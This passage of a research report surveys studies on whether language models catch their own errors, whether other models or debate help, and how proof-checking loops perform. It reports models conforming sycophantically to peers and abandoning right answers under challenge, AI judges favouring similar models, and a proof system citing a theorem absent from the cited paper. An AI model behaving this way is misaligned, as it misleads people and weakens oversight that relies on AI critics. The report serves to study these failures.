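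The test uses 286 trivial questions with wrong answers (such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 maths problems with an inserted reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models that answer without lengthy reasoning, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in user messages but only 42.7% of those in its own replies, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

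Training data probably accounts for much of this. Most examples used to train chat models show a polished answer, without a mistake being caught partway through. In five common chat datasets, the median example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets of output from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, although almost none of the examples were about maths.

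Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. This may be an easy way to improve self-critique, but every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The 2023 results suggest that this could be a significant problem.

The benchmark's author also compared a small Llama model's internal activations in the two versions of the maths test and found a consistent difference. Shifting the activations towards the user-message state raised the model's success rate on its own errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, still far below the 65.2% it achieved when the error was actually in the user's message. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

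### Does the gap persist in reasoning models?

In models that reason at length before answering, the gap is small and sometimes reversed. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-235B recovered from errors in its own reply 32.8% of the time with reasoning turned off and 87.6% of the time with it on. All the reasoning models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer models.

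A model can correct its own errors about as often as the user's and still miss many of both. After training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a Llama model solved 65.6% of the hardest problems when the error was its own and 62.5% when it was the user's, so it still failed on about a third of the problems in both versions.

The 64.5% figure also comes from inserted errors rather than the model's own mistakes. The author ran a second test with errors that three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) had made and left uncorrected. When the errors were moved into a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This test is probably closer to what happens when a loop passes a claim from its proposer to a fresh critic running on the same model. If a model gets a claim wrong because it lacks some knowledge, changing the apparent author won't supply that knowledge. Larger models might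 do better.

The author suggests that multi-agent systems could reduce the blind spot by showing each model's output to another as outside text, although agents can also adopt a peer's wrong answer.

### A fresh session, then a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared all three kinds of critic on the same texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. The same model then planted five errors in each, ranging from wrong facts to missing functions, for a total of 150. Song tested ten reviewing arrangements, running each three times on all 30 texts, for a total of 900 review sessions.

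The table uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is high only when both are high. A program checked whether each of a critic's comments matched a planted error. Comments that didn't match one counted as false positives, even if they pointed to a real defect.

| Critic | Saw the original request? | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
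| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
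| Claude, same conversation, second pass | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Moving Claude to a fresh session made little difference. Its detection rate fell slightly, its precision rose, and the difference in F1 was not significant (p = 0.26). The higher-scoring fresh critic also did not see the original request, so the comparison changes both the session and the information the critic had. A fresh critic that did see the request scored below self-critique.

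An earlier preprint by Song reported a significant advantage for the fresh session, but that test used only the first of three runs. The fresh critic's F1 was 37.2% in that run and 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

Changing the model as well gave the highest scores, but only when the new model was GPT-5.4. Its F1 was about 3.5 points higher than the fresh Claude critic's. This difference was not significant either, but with only 30 texts, the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three outside models, had some of the lowest detection rates in the table.

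Only repeated self-critique differed significantly from the fresh Claude critic, and it did worse (adjusted p = 0.011). After Claude reviewed a text, it was told in the same conversation that it might have missed something and should check again, especially the parts it had not mentioned. Detection and precision were both lower than with a single pass of self-critique. The instruction may be partly responsible, since it steered the second review away from errors already reported. In another earlier preprint, Song found that repeated review increased false positives by 62% without finding more errors.

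The best critic also depended on the type of text. On code, the fresh Claude critic had an F1 of 40.7%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 37.2%. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four with Claude (17.4% to 24.5%). Song reports no margins of error for these figures. Missing functions were hard for every critic to detect, and even GPT-5.4 found only about 20% of them. The deletions in Litvak's psychology papers were similarly hard to detect.

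Outside models also raised their own kind of false alarm, caused by gaps in their knowledge. A keyword search found 187 such cases among their 1,995 false flags, though nobody checked the results by hand. In 136 of these, the critic said a feature or tool mentioned in the text did not exist. A critic might make the same mistake about a recent scientific result that was not in its training data.

### One outside review or two reviews by the same model

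A developer who can afford two reviews may care less about which single critic is best than about which pair finds the most errors. Song counted the planted errors that at least one review in each pair had found, using GPT-5.4 without the original request:

| Pair of reviews | Errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Fresh Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |
| Two fresh Claude reviews | 64 (42.7%) |
| Self-critique and GPT-5.4 | 77 (51.3%) |
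| Self-critique and a second pass | 53 (35.3%) |

The first pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the second (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). But part of this lead came from GPT-5.4 being a better critic of these texts. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two fresh Claude reviews combined.

Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a fairer test of whether using different models helps. On the 29 texts where both reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The gain of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (adjusted p = 0.184), with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3. Mixing models may therefore have helped a little or not at all.

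The first pair in the table was also among the better combinations of runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of fresh Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Even the weakest mixed pair found more errors than the strongest Claude pair, but these pairs reuse the same few runs, so they are not separate experiments.

The study has more serious weaknesses, most of which Song sets out in detail:

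- It has one author, and none of its main material is scientific. The errors were planted, so they don't show how a model handles mistakes from its own reasoning.
- The Claude reviews exist only as transcribed records, with no raw output to compare them against. Song excluded one whole run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.
- Nobody checked the matching program by hand. It looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings.
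- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and there is no record of which directory that was. None of its comments mentioned the list of planted errors.
- Each outside model differs from Claude in both identity and ability, so the design cannot separate the two.

Two smaller checks don't settle the question. On 12 news articles with 43 known errors, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors over three reviews and fresh Claude critics found 55.8%. Together they found 86.0%, but over six reviews rather than three. On 900 older model responses from a public dataset, replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus changed the detection rate by 0.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

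### When two critics miss the same errors

A second critic adds more when it misses different claims from the first. Suppose two critics each flag 60 of 100 wrong claims and miss 40. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given claim is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they flag about 84. If both miss the same 40 claims, they still flag only 60.

Two critics can miss the same errors even if they have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong claims contain a plain error, which each critic finds with a probability of 0.9, and the other 50 contain a subtle error, which each finds with a probability of 0.3. Each critic flags 60 claims on average. Both miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.5 of the plain errors and 0.7 × 0.7 × 50 = 24.5 of the subtle ones, or 25 in total, so together they flag 75.

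A second critic also adds false alarms. If each critic independently flags 10% of correct claims, together they flag 19%. The table shows the results when the loop rejects every claim that either critic flags. The last column applies the earlier formula, (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), to the pair's combined rates.

| Critics | Wrong claims flagged | Right claims flagged | Passing multiplies the odds that a claim is right by |
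|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 60% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Two, with independent misses | 84% | 19% | 5.1 |
| Two, with some errors harder for both | 75% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Two, with identical misses | 60% | 19% | 2.0 |

In the last row, adding the second critic makes the filter worse. It catches no additional wrong claims and rejects more right ones.

Song's results lie between the extremes. In the first run, the fresh Claude critic found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their findings had been independent, both would have found about 24 of the same errors, and together they would have found about 96. Instead, they had 35 in common and found 85 in total. Part of the extra overlap is probably because some errors were easier to find than others. Claude and GPT-5.4 each found about half of the factual errors but far fewer of the errors that depended on how the text would be used in practice.

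We can also compare which errors the reviews found. Two fresh Claude reviews overlapped by 52% on average, meaning that both found 52% of the errors that either one found. A fresh Claude review overlapped by 60% with self-critique, 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. So there is no sign that a fresh session changed which errors Claude noticed, but the other models noticed somewhat different ones. Some of the lower overlap with those models may reflect differences in how many errors each model found.

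The benefit of adding models ran out quickly. A third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total from 85 errors to 87.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Larger studies have measured how much models' mistakes overlap on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Restricting the comparison to questions both models got wrong matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

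On HELM, a public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

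Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same underlying architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these factors. According to the HELM regression, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with about 52% for two models one standard deviation below average. Sharing a company adds only 2 percentage points. Using a critic from a different developer may therefore add less independence than expected.

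Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, *c*obs, and compares it with the share expected by chance, *c*exp:

*k = (c*obs *− c*exp*) / (1 − c*exp*)*

Two independent models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ should both be right or both be wrong on a share *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) of questions. If each is 90% accurate, that share is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. If they actually match on 91%, then *k* = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independence and a perfect match.

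This measure treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues' own version, CAPA, counts them as a disagreement and also uses the probability each model gives to every option. They report that CAPA also shows mistakes becoming more similar as models become more capable.

One possible reason for this is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Another is that better models get the easy questions right, so the questions they still miss more often have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Neither study fully removes this second effect. CAPA's baseline assumes that a model's errors fall at random across the questions, so two models with no shared flaws would still score above zero if some questions are harder for all models.

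Whatever the cause, shared mistakes weaken a critic, because it will probably pass a false claim if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It also gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong.

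Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

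These studies measured how models answer questions, and a model that gives a wrong answer might still notice the error in somebody else's working. The strongest available model will usually find the most errors, but if the pattern carries over to criticism, it may also share more of a strong proposer's mistakes than a weaker model would. Developers can measure this directly by running candidate critics on claims that the proposer is known to have got wrong and counting the ones that every critic misses.

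## When do repeated exchanges entrench an error?

Different models often make the same mistakes even before they see each other's answers. Debate can add to these shared mistakes, because each model reads the others' answers and may adopt a wrong one. In most of the experiments below, debate increased agreement but either lowered accuracy or raised it less than a simpler method did. The risk seems greatest when most models start with the same wrong answer or a wrong answer comes first, and when the models can't tell from the arguments which answer is right.

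### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose three models debate 100 claims, each of them true or false, and the majority decides. In this invented example, every disagreement ends in a unanimous answer:

| Models with the right answer | Claims before the debate | Claims after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 40 | 60 |
| Two | 25 | 0 |
| One | 15 | 0 |
| None | 20 | 40 |

After the debate, the number of claims on which all three models agree rises from 60 to all 100, but the number on which the majority is right falls from 65 to 60. Someone who measured only agreement would therefore think the debate had gone well. Of the 25 claims that two models initially got right, all three end up right on 17 and wrong on 8. Of the 15 that only one model initially got right, all three end up right on 3 and wrong on 12. In total, 23 individual answers change from wrong to right and 28 from right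 to wrong.

Models may give up right answers when challenged, even when the challenge contains no argument. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions from seven tests, then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. They changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But about 88% of its first answers were right, so its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

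The wording of the challenge also mattered. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 22.9 points, and "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered it by 7.2. All ten models are now obsolete. A debate at least gives a model other answers and some reasoning, so the model may have a good reason to change its answer.

### Debates between stronger and weaker models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The teams answered questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (school and university subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). The debates followed the design of Du and colleagues, with two rounds of revision. The researchers took a majority vote before and after the debate, using 100 questions per test and repeating each experiment five times. The table gives the accuracy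 of four of the teams:

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across all ten teams and three tests, accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 cases and rose in the other 9. It fell for every team on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are small compared with the standard errors, which mostly lie between 1 and 4 points, but some are larger, such as the drop from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU for the team of one Llama and two Mistrals, which left it close to random guessing. Debate often did worse than the vote taken before it, even though the debate produced nine answers and the vote used only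 three.

The largest gain was 5.6 points on MMLU, for the team with one of each of the three models. But that team scored only 63.4% after debating, while GPT-4o-mini, one of its members, scored 82.6% alone.

Overall, the models changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They also gave up right answers more readily in the second round than in the first. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it. Switching can be reasonable in that case, since the others' disagreement is some evidence of a mistake, but it becomes a problem when two weaker models share the same error.

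Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful changes with an idea from political surveys, in which people show less partisan bias on factual questions if they are paid for right answers. They told the models that each right answer would earn a fixed payoff and each wrong answer nothing, and that the goal was to maximise the total. Harmful changes did not become significantly less common, and in many cases they became more common. One possible explanation is that payment works on survey respondents who know the right answer but prefer to give another, while a promised payoff doesn't help a model that can't tell which of two solutions is right. The researchers also only described the payoff in the prompt and did not train the models on it.

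### Comparing debate with revising alone

A drop in accuracy after a debate could come from seeing the other models' answers or just from having to answer again. *The Cost of Consensus* used two controls to separate these causes. Ten copies of one model answered a question, revised their answers twice, and then voted. In the debate, each copy saw its own previous answer and those of the other nine, with short explanations and stated confidence. In one control, the copies saw solutions to unrelated problems instead. In the other, called isolated self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer.

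The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Agreement is the average share of copies that gave the most common answer.

| What each copy saw besides its own answer | Agreement | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The other copies' answers | 90.1% | 60.7% |
| Solutions to unrelated problems | 80.5% | 65.0% |
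| Nothing | 81.7% | 66.7% |

Debate produced the most agreement and the lowest accuracy. The study tested three models on two sets of questions. In all six combinations, debate scored below isolated self-correction while using 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Compared with the better of the two controls, debate was significantly worse in four combinations. The other two, both with Llama 3.1 8B, were inconclusive.

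This is consistent with the poor results for self-critique in 2023, because here ten copies revised separately, so their mistakes could partly cancel out in the vote.

On GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school problems with unusually large numbers, Qwen even did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading its peers' solutions to the same problem (58.8%). The unrelated solutions, which served as a control, may have included useful arithmetic, but solutions to the same problem should have been at least as useful.

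The researchers describe three ways debate fails. In one, which they call *sycophantic conformity*, copies adopt the most common answer from the previous round. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen did this 85.5% of the time, and still 77.2% of the time when each copy saw only two peers. These rates include copies that adopted a right answer, so they don't measure harm by themselves.

In *contextual fragility*, the longer prompt disrupts reasoning that was previously correct. During debate on GSM-Hard, 70.0% of Ministral-3-8B's right answers became wrong, and only 10.7% of its wrong answers were corrected. Conformity was not the main cause, because the model's copies agreed less than they did under self-correction. But many of the answers that seemed to become wrong may have been cut off before the end, since each response was limited to 350 tokens. With the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's answers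 became invalid.

*Consensus collapse* occurs when some copies have the right answer but the vote produces a wrong one. On MMLU-Hard, at least one Llama copy was right on 69.3% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 45.0%. The researchers treat this gap as lost knowledge. That probably overstates the loss, because ten random guesses among four options would include the right answer 94% of the time.

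Guessing can't explain the results on GSM-Hard, where the answers are large numbers. In the Qwen debates, the share of problems on which at least one copy was right rose from 39.7% to 66.3% in the second round. It then fell to 64.5% in the third, so that round eliminated the right answer on more problems than it introduced one. With isolated self-correction, the share rose to 70.0% in the second round and 70.3% in the third.

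On MMLU-Hard, the debating copies of Qwen corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and gave up only 12.9% of their right ones, but the team still did worse than with self-correction. The researchers attribute this to the vote, but the break-even formula from earlier in the report offers a simpler explanation. Gains and losses balance at 0.189/(0.189 + 0.129), or about 59% accuracy, and the copies averaged 59.9% in the last round. The debate may have had little left to gain, while self-correction had a higher limit.

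All three models are small. In a preliminary test, copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the most common answer 95.4% of the time, so size alone may not solve the problem. The study didn't test models that reason at length before answering.

### How often debaters abandon right answers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Teams of two or three debated for five rounds on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers looked at questions on which the debaters first disagreed and at least one was right. They then measured how often the debate failed to end with every debater right:

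| Debaters | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 55% to 63% | 80% to 86% |
| Three | 27% to 37% | 43% to 52% |

This measure counts a debate that is still split at the end as a failure, so it overstates how often the models settled on a wrong answer. The lower rates for three debaters don't necessarily show that a third debater makes the others more willing to keep their answers. When members disagree at the start, a team of three can have two members right, while a team of two can have at most one. These questions were also a minority, and for pairs of identical models on MMLU-Pro, the failures made up about 10% of all questions.

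To find out why debaters abandoned right answers, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how much each debater echoed the others without reasoning independently. Across the CommonsenseQA experiments, the ratings correlated closely with how often debaters abandoned right answers (*r* = 0.90). But the two measures overlap, because a debater that switches to a peer's wrong answer tends to raise both. The ratings also tended to rise in later rounds.

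The researchers then changed the debaters' behaviour directly with eight sets of instructions, which ranged from putting accuracy first, even if that meant disagreeing, to pleasing the others. The most agreeable teams generally did worst, but the effect on final accuracy was small. For two Qwen copies on CommonsenseQA, accuracy varied only from 82.0% to 83.9% across all combinations of instructions.

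### The first speaker's advantage

In the debates described so far, every model gave its first answer separately. In other systems the models speak in turn, so only the first speaker answers without reading another model's answer. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested whether the order changes the result in *When Order Matters*. They teamed one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one and had the stronger model speak either first or last. The debate ran for four rounds, and a majority vote of the three final answers decided the team's answer. They repeated this with ten pairs of models.

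On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, average accuracy was 60.7% when the stronger model spoke first and 58.6% when it spoke last. The order had a larger effect on which answer prevailed. The researchers looked at questions on which the stronger and weaker models had disagreed when asked alone, and on which the debate ended with one of those two answers. The stronger model's answer prevailed 74.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 53.6% when it spoke last.

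In all ten pairs, the stronger model had more influence when it spoke first. With this order, accuracy was higher in six pairs, lower in three and the same in one. Across all four tests in the study, however, accuracy was significantly higher when the stronger model spoke first, at 68.8% against 66.4%.

Speaking order can keep a right answer out of a debate entirely, as one question from another of the tests shows. It asked what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. When asked alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke after two copies of a smaller Gemini model, which had both chosen the thickness of the key, it immediately agreed with them. None of the models mentioned the right answer in any of the four rounds.

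A developer could prevent this by having each model record an answer before reading the others. The order in which the models then read the answers might still matter, but it's unclear whether earlier or later ones have more influence. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers placed later in the prompt had more influence. In *The Cost of Consensus*, the copies tended to favour the most confident peer, whose answer came first in the list.

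### Two theorems that point in opposite directions

Theorists disagree about whether debate improves answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) models debate as a process in which the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves that debate makes a right answer more likely. The two results rest on different assumptions about how a model uses the answers it reads.

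In the model used by Choi and colleagues, each debater keeps a count of the support for each answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, and it picks its next answer at random, using these shares as probabilities. For each response it reads from another debater, it adds one to the count for the answer given. The simplest version assumes that all debaters start with the same beliefs and that every response adds the same amount, however good its reasoning.

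Suppose the right answer has *a* of the *A* counts, and a debater now reads *m* responses. Each response is right with probability *a*/*A*, so on average *ma*/*A* of them are right. The expected belief after reading them is

*(a + ma/A) / (A + m) = a/A*

which is the same as before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Individual debates can still move in either direction, but the movements cancel out on average.

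A majority vote can become less accurate even if the debaters' average belief does not change. In an invented example with two possible answers, five debaters each start with three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 60%. Before any exchange, all five agree 8.8% of the time, and the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Each debater then adds all five responses, including its own, to its counts and answers again. All five now agree 12.3% of the time, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. Whichever answer happened to be more common in the first round gained support, even though nobody made a persuasive argument for it.

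Hu and colleagues assume that a debater learns something from the content of each response. A question can have several interpretations, which they call concepts, and one of them is correct. The debater starts with some belief in each concept and updates it using Bayes' rule:

*belief in a concept ∝ prior belief × P(question | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response n | concept)*

A response therefore raises belief in the correct concept if it is more probable under that concept than under the others. The theorem's main assumptions, in plain words, are:

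- Debaters are more likely to answer correctly if they have the correct concept.
- The question itself is more probable under the correct concept than under any other.
- No debater completely rules out any concept.
- Once the concept is fixed, the responses are independent of each other.
- At least one of the first responses is more probable under the correct concept than under any other.

The argument is that this one good response shifts the other debaters towards the correct concept, which makes their next answers more likely to be right. After enough rounds, the debate should beat a majority vote on the first answers.

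But one good response may not outweigh two bad ones. Suppose the good response is three times as probable under the correct concept as under a wrong one, and each bad one is half as probable under the correct concept as under the wrong one. Together the three responses multiply the odds of the correct concept by 3 × ½ × ½, or ¾, so the debaters' belief in it falls. The listed assumptions don't rule this out. The independence assumption is also doubtful after the first round. If two debaters copy a third, the formula still counts their responses as three separate pieces of evidence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying may violate the assumption.

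Which theorem applies depends on whether a right answer has more influence than a wrong one. The model of Choi and colleagues gives every response equal weight, while the other model gives a good response more weight because the debaters can recognise that it fits the question. Debate should therefore help most when models can recognise a good argument, for instance by checking a calculation. The results of Wynn and colleagues loosely fit this, since six of their ten teams improved on maths problems but none did on everyday knowledge.

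The experiments by Hu and colleagues don't always match their theorem. The researchers had models judge other models' answers and debate their verdicts until a statistical test found that the verdicts had stabilised. On LLMBar, which tests how well models judge which response is better, debate beat the majority vote for all four models, by up to 4.1 points. But on BIG-Bench, a reasoning test, debate lowered Qwen's accuracy from 76.6% to 72.2% and Llama's from 81.8% to 74.0%. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed there. The theorem also compares debate only with a vote on the first answers, so it doesn't show that debate would beat a vote that used the same amount of computing.

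### Do the remedies beat an equal-compute baseline?

Debate can produce much higher scores than a single answer. In the speaking-order study, the stronger models averaged 62.3% alone across the four tests. Debates in which they spoke first averaged 68.8%, although the other two debaters scored only 41.3% alone. Yao and colleagues found that two Qwen models and one Llama model debating together scored 73.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone. The score was 74.2% when a judge chose among the debaters' answers.

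These are among the strongest results in favour of debate, but the comparisons are unequal. Each debate in the speaking-order study produced twelve responses, while the model working alone produced one. The prompt also asked for very brief explanations, so the stronger model had little room to reason in its single answer.

Several remedies are meant to reduce conformity while keeping the benefits of debate. One is to use different models, which may make different mistakes. When Yao and colleagues replaced one of three Qwen models with Llama, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 85.6% to 85.9% on CommonsenseQA. Both differences could easily be due to chance. In teams of two without a judge, replacing one Qwen with Llama lowered accuracy on both tests. A different model probably has to be about as good as the others to help.

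Assigned dissent has produced small gains. When a Qwen model and a Llama model debated CommonsenseQA questions, the best of 81 combinations of instructions raised accuracy from 81.0% to 82.1%. This gain is probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best combination using the same questions. The 82.1% was also below the 85.5% that Qwen scored alone.

Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to keep its answer unless it saw strong counter-evidence. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points, to 68.1%, when the stronger model spoke last. Letting it speak first without any such instruction worked slightly better. Giving the same instruction to the weaker models instead of the stronger one lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The remedy therefore requires developers to know which model is more likely to be right, and they may not know this for a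 new scientific claim.

The copies in *The Cost of Consensus* reported their confidence with every answer, but these reports did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the Qwen debates on MMLU-Hard, average confidence was 95.1% and average accuracy was 59.9%. Copies with the right answer were only 1.4 points more confident than those with the wrong one. The difference was 4.2 points when the copies revised alone, so debate seems to have made confidence even less informative. Every debate in the study included these reports, so we can't tell whether leaving them out would have improved accuracy.

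None of these studies tested a remedy against a vote with the same computing budget. *The Cost of Consensus* comes closest. It compared debate with isolated self-correction, with both methods producing the same number of answers, and self-correction scored higher while using less computation. In the matched-budget tests described earlier, voting usually equalled or beat ordinary debate, though one study found a slight advantage for debate. A fair test of the speaking-order remedy would compare the twelve-response debate with a vote over twelve independent answers from the stronger model alone. If the debate still scored higher, the weaker models would have contributed something that the stronger model could not produce through repeated attempts.

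## Do the loops produce correct mathematical proofs?

Most of the debates above ended in a short answer that researchers could check against an answer key. A proof is closer to a scientific claim, because it can run to many pages and someone has to read it to check it. On research-level problems in 2026, the best loop solved one or two more problems out of ten than single queries to a similar model, at roughly 30 to 50 times the cost. Nobody has shown that it would beat many independent attempts with the same budget. Better-designed critics reject far more wrong proofs than a simple vote does, but they still accept many.

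### Why proofs are a useful test

A proof is correct if every step follows from earlier steps or from established results, so experts can determine whether it is correct by reading it, without running an experiment. One wrong step makes the proof incorrect. If a proof has 50 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of being right.

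The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten such problems, in fields ranging from computability theory to stochastic differential equations. The mathematicians' own proofs took at most eight pages, and several leading models had already failed to solve the problems in 30-minute trials. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

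Two or three specialists then graded each of the 39 anonymised solutions as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as a pass. Referees were to give a solution with an error minor revisions only if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. Poor writing and missing citations could not lower a correct solution's grade below minor revisions.

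Even experts sometimes disagree about a proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses these solutions to test automatic proof checkers. It excludes the solutions from one system whose proofs were full of errors, and every solution the referees disagreed on. That leaves 16 of the 39 solutions, 13 flawed and three correct.

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hard ones. Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the results they needed. On a metric geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Everything after the quotation followed correctly, so a critic that checked only the logic between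 steps would have found few faults.

### How a loop checks and revises a proof

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a simple loop called Rethlas. The proposer writes a file of lemmas, each with a statement and a proof, and ends with the main theorem in its original wording. A critic then checks the smallest deductions one at a time for invalid steps, missing hypotheses and cited results that don't apply. It returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and hints for repair. The proposer revises and resubmits the file. The loop accepts a proof only when the critic reports no critical errors and no gaps.

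The proposer keeps its history from round to round, so it has a record of which approaches failed. Each submission goes to a fresh critic with no history of earlier rounds. Liu argues that models, like human authors, tend to believe their own proofs.

Two designs from 2025 also separate proving from checking. One used some instances of GPT-5 as provers and others as verifiers. The other, Huang and Yang's pipeline for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, required a proof to pass its verifier repeatedly, so one mistaken check is less likely to let a wrong proof through.

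Strict rules like these probably reject some sound proofs, since mathematicians routinely leave small gaps for the reader to fill. Liu reports several successes for Rethlas. On a problem about algebraic groups, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas running GPT-5.5 gave a correct one in 44 minutes. But Liu helped develop the system and chose the examples, so these successes don't show how often the loop helps.

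### ProofCouncil in the First Proof test

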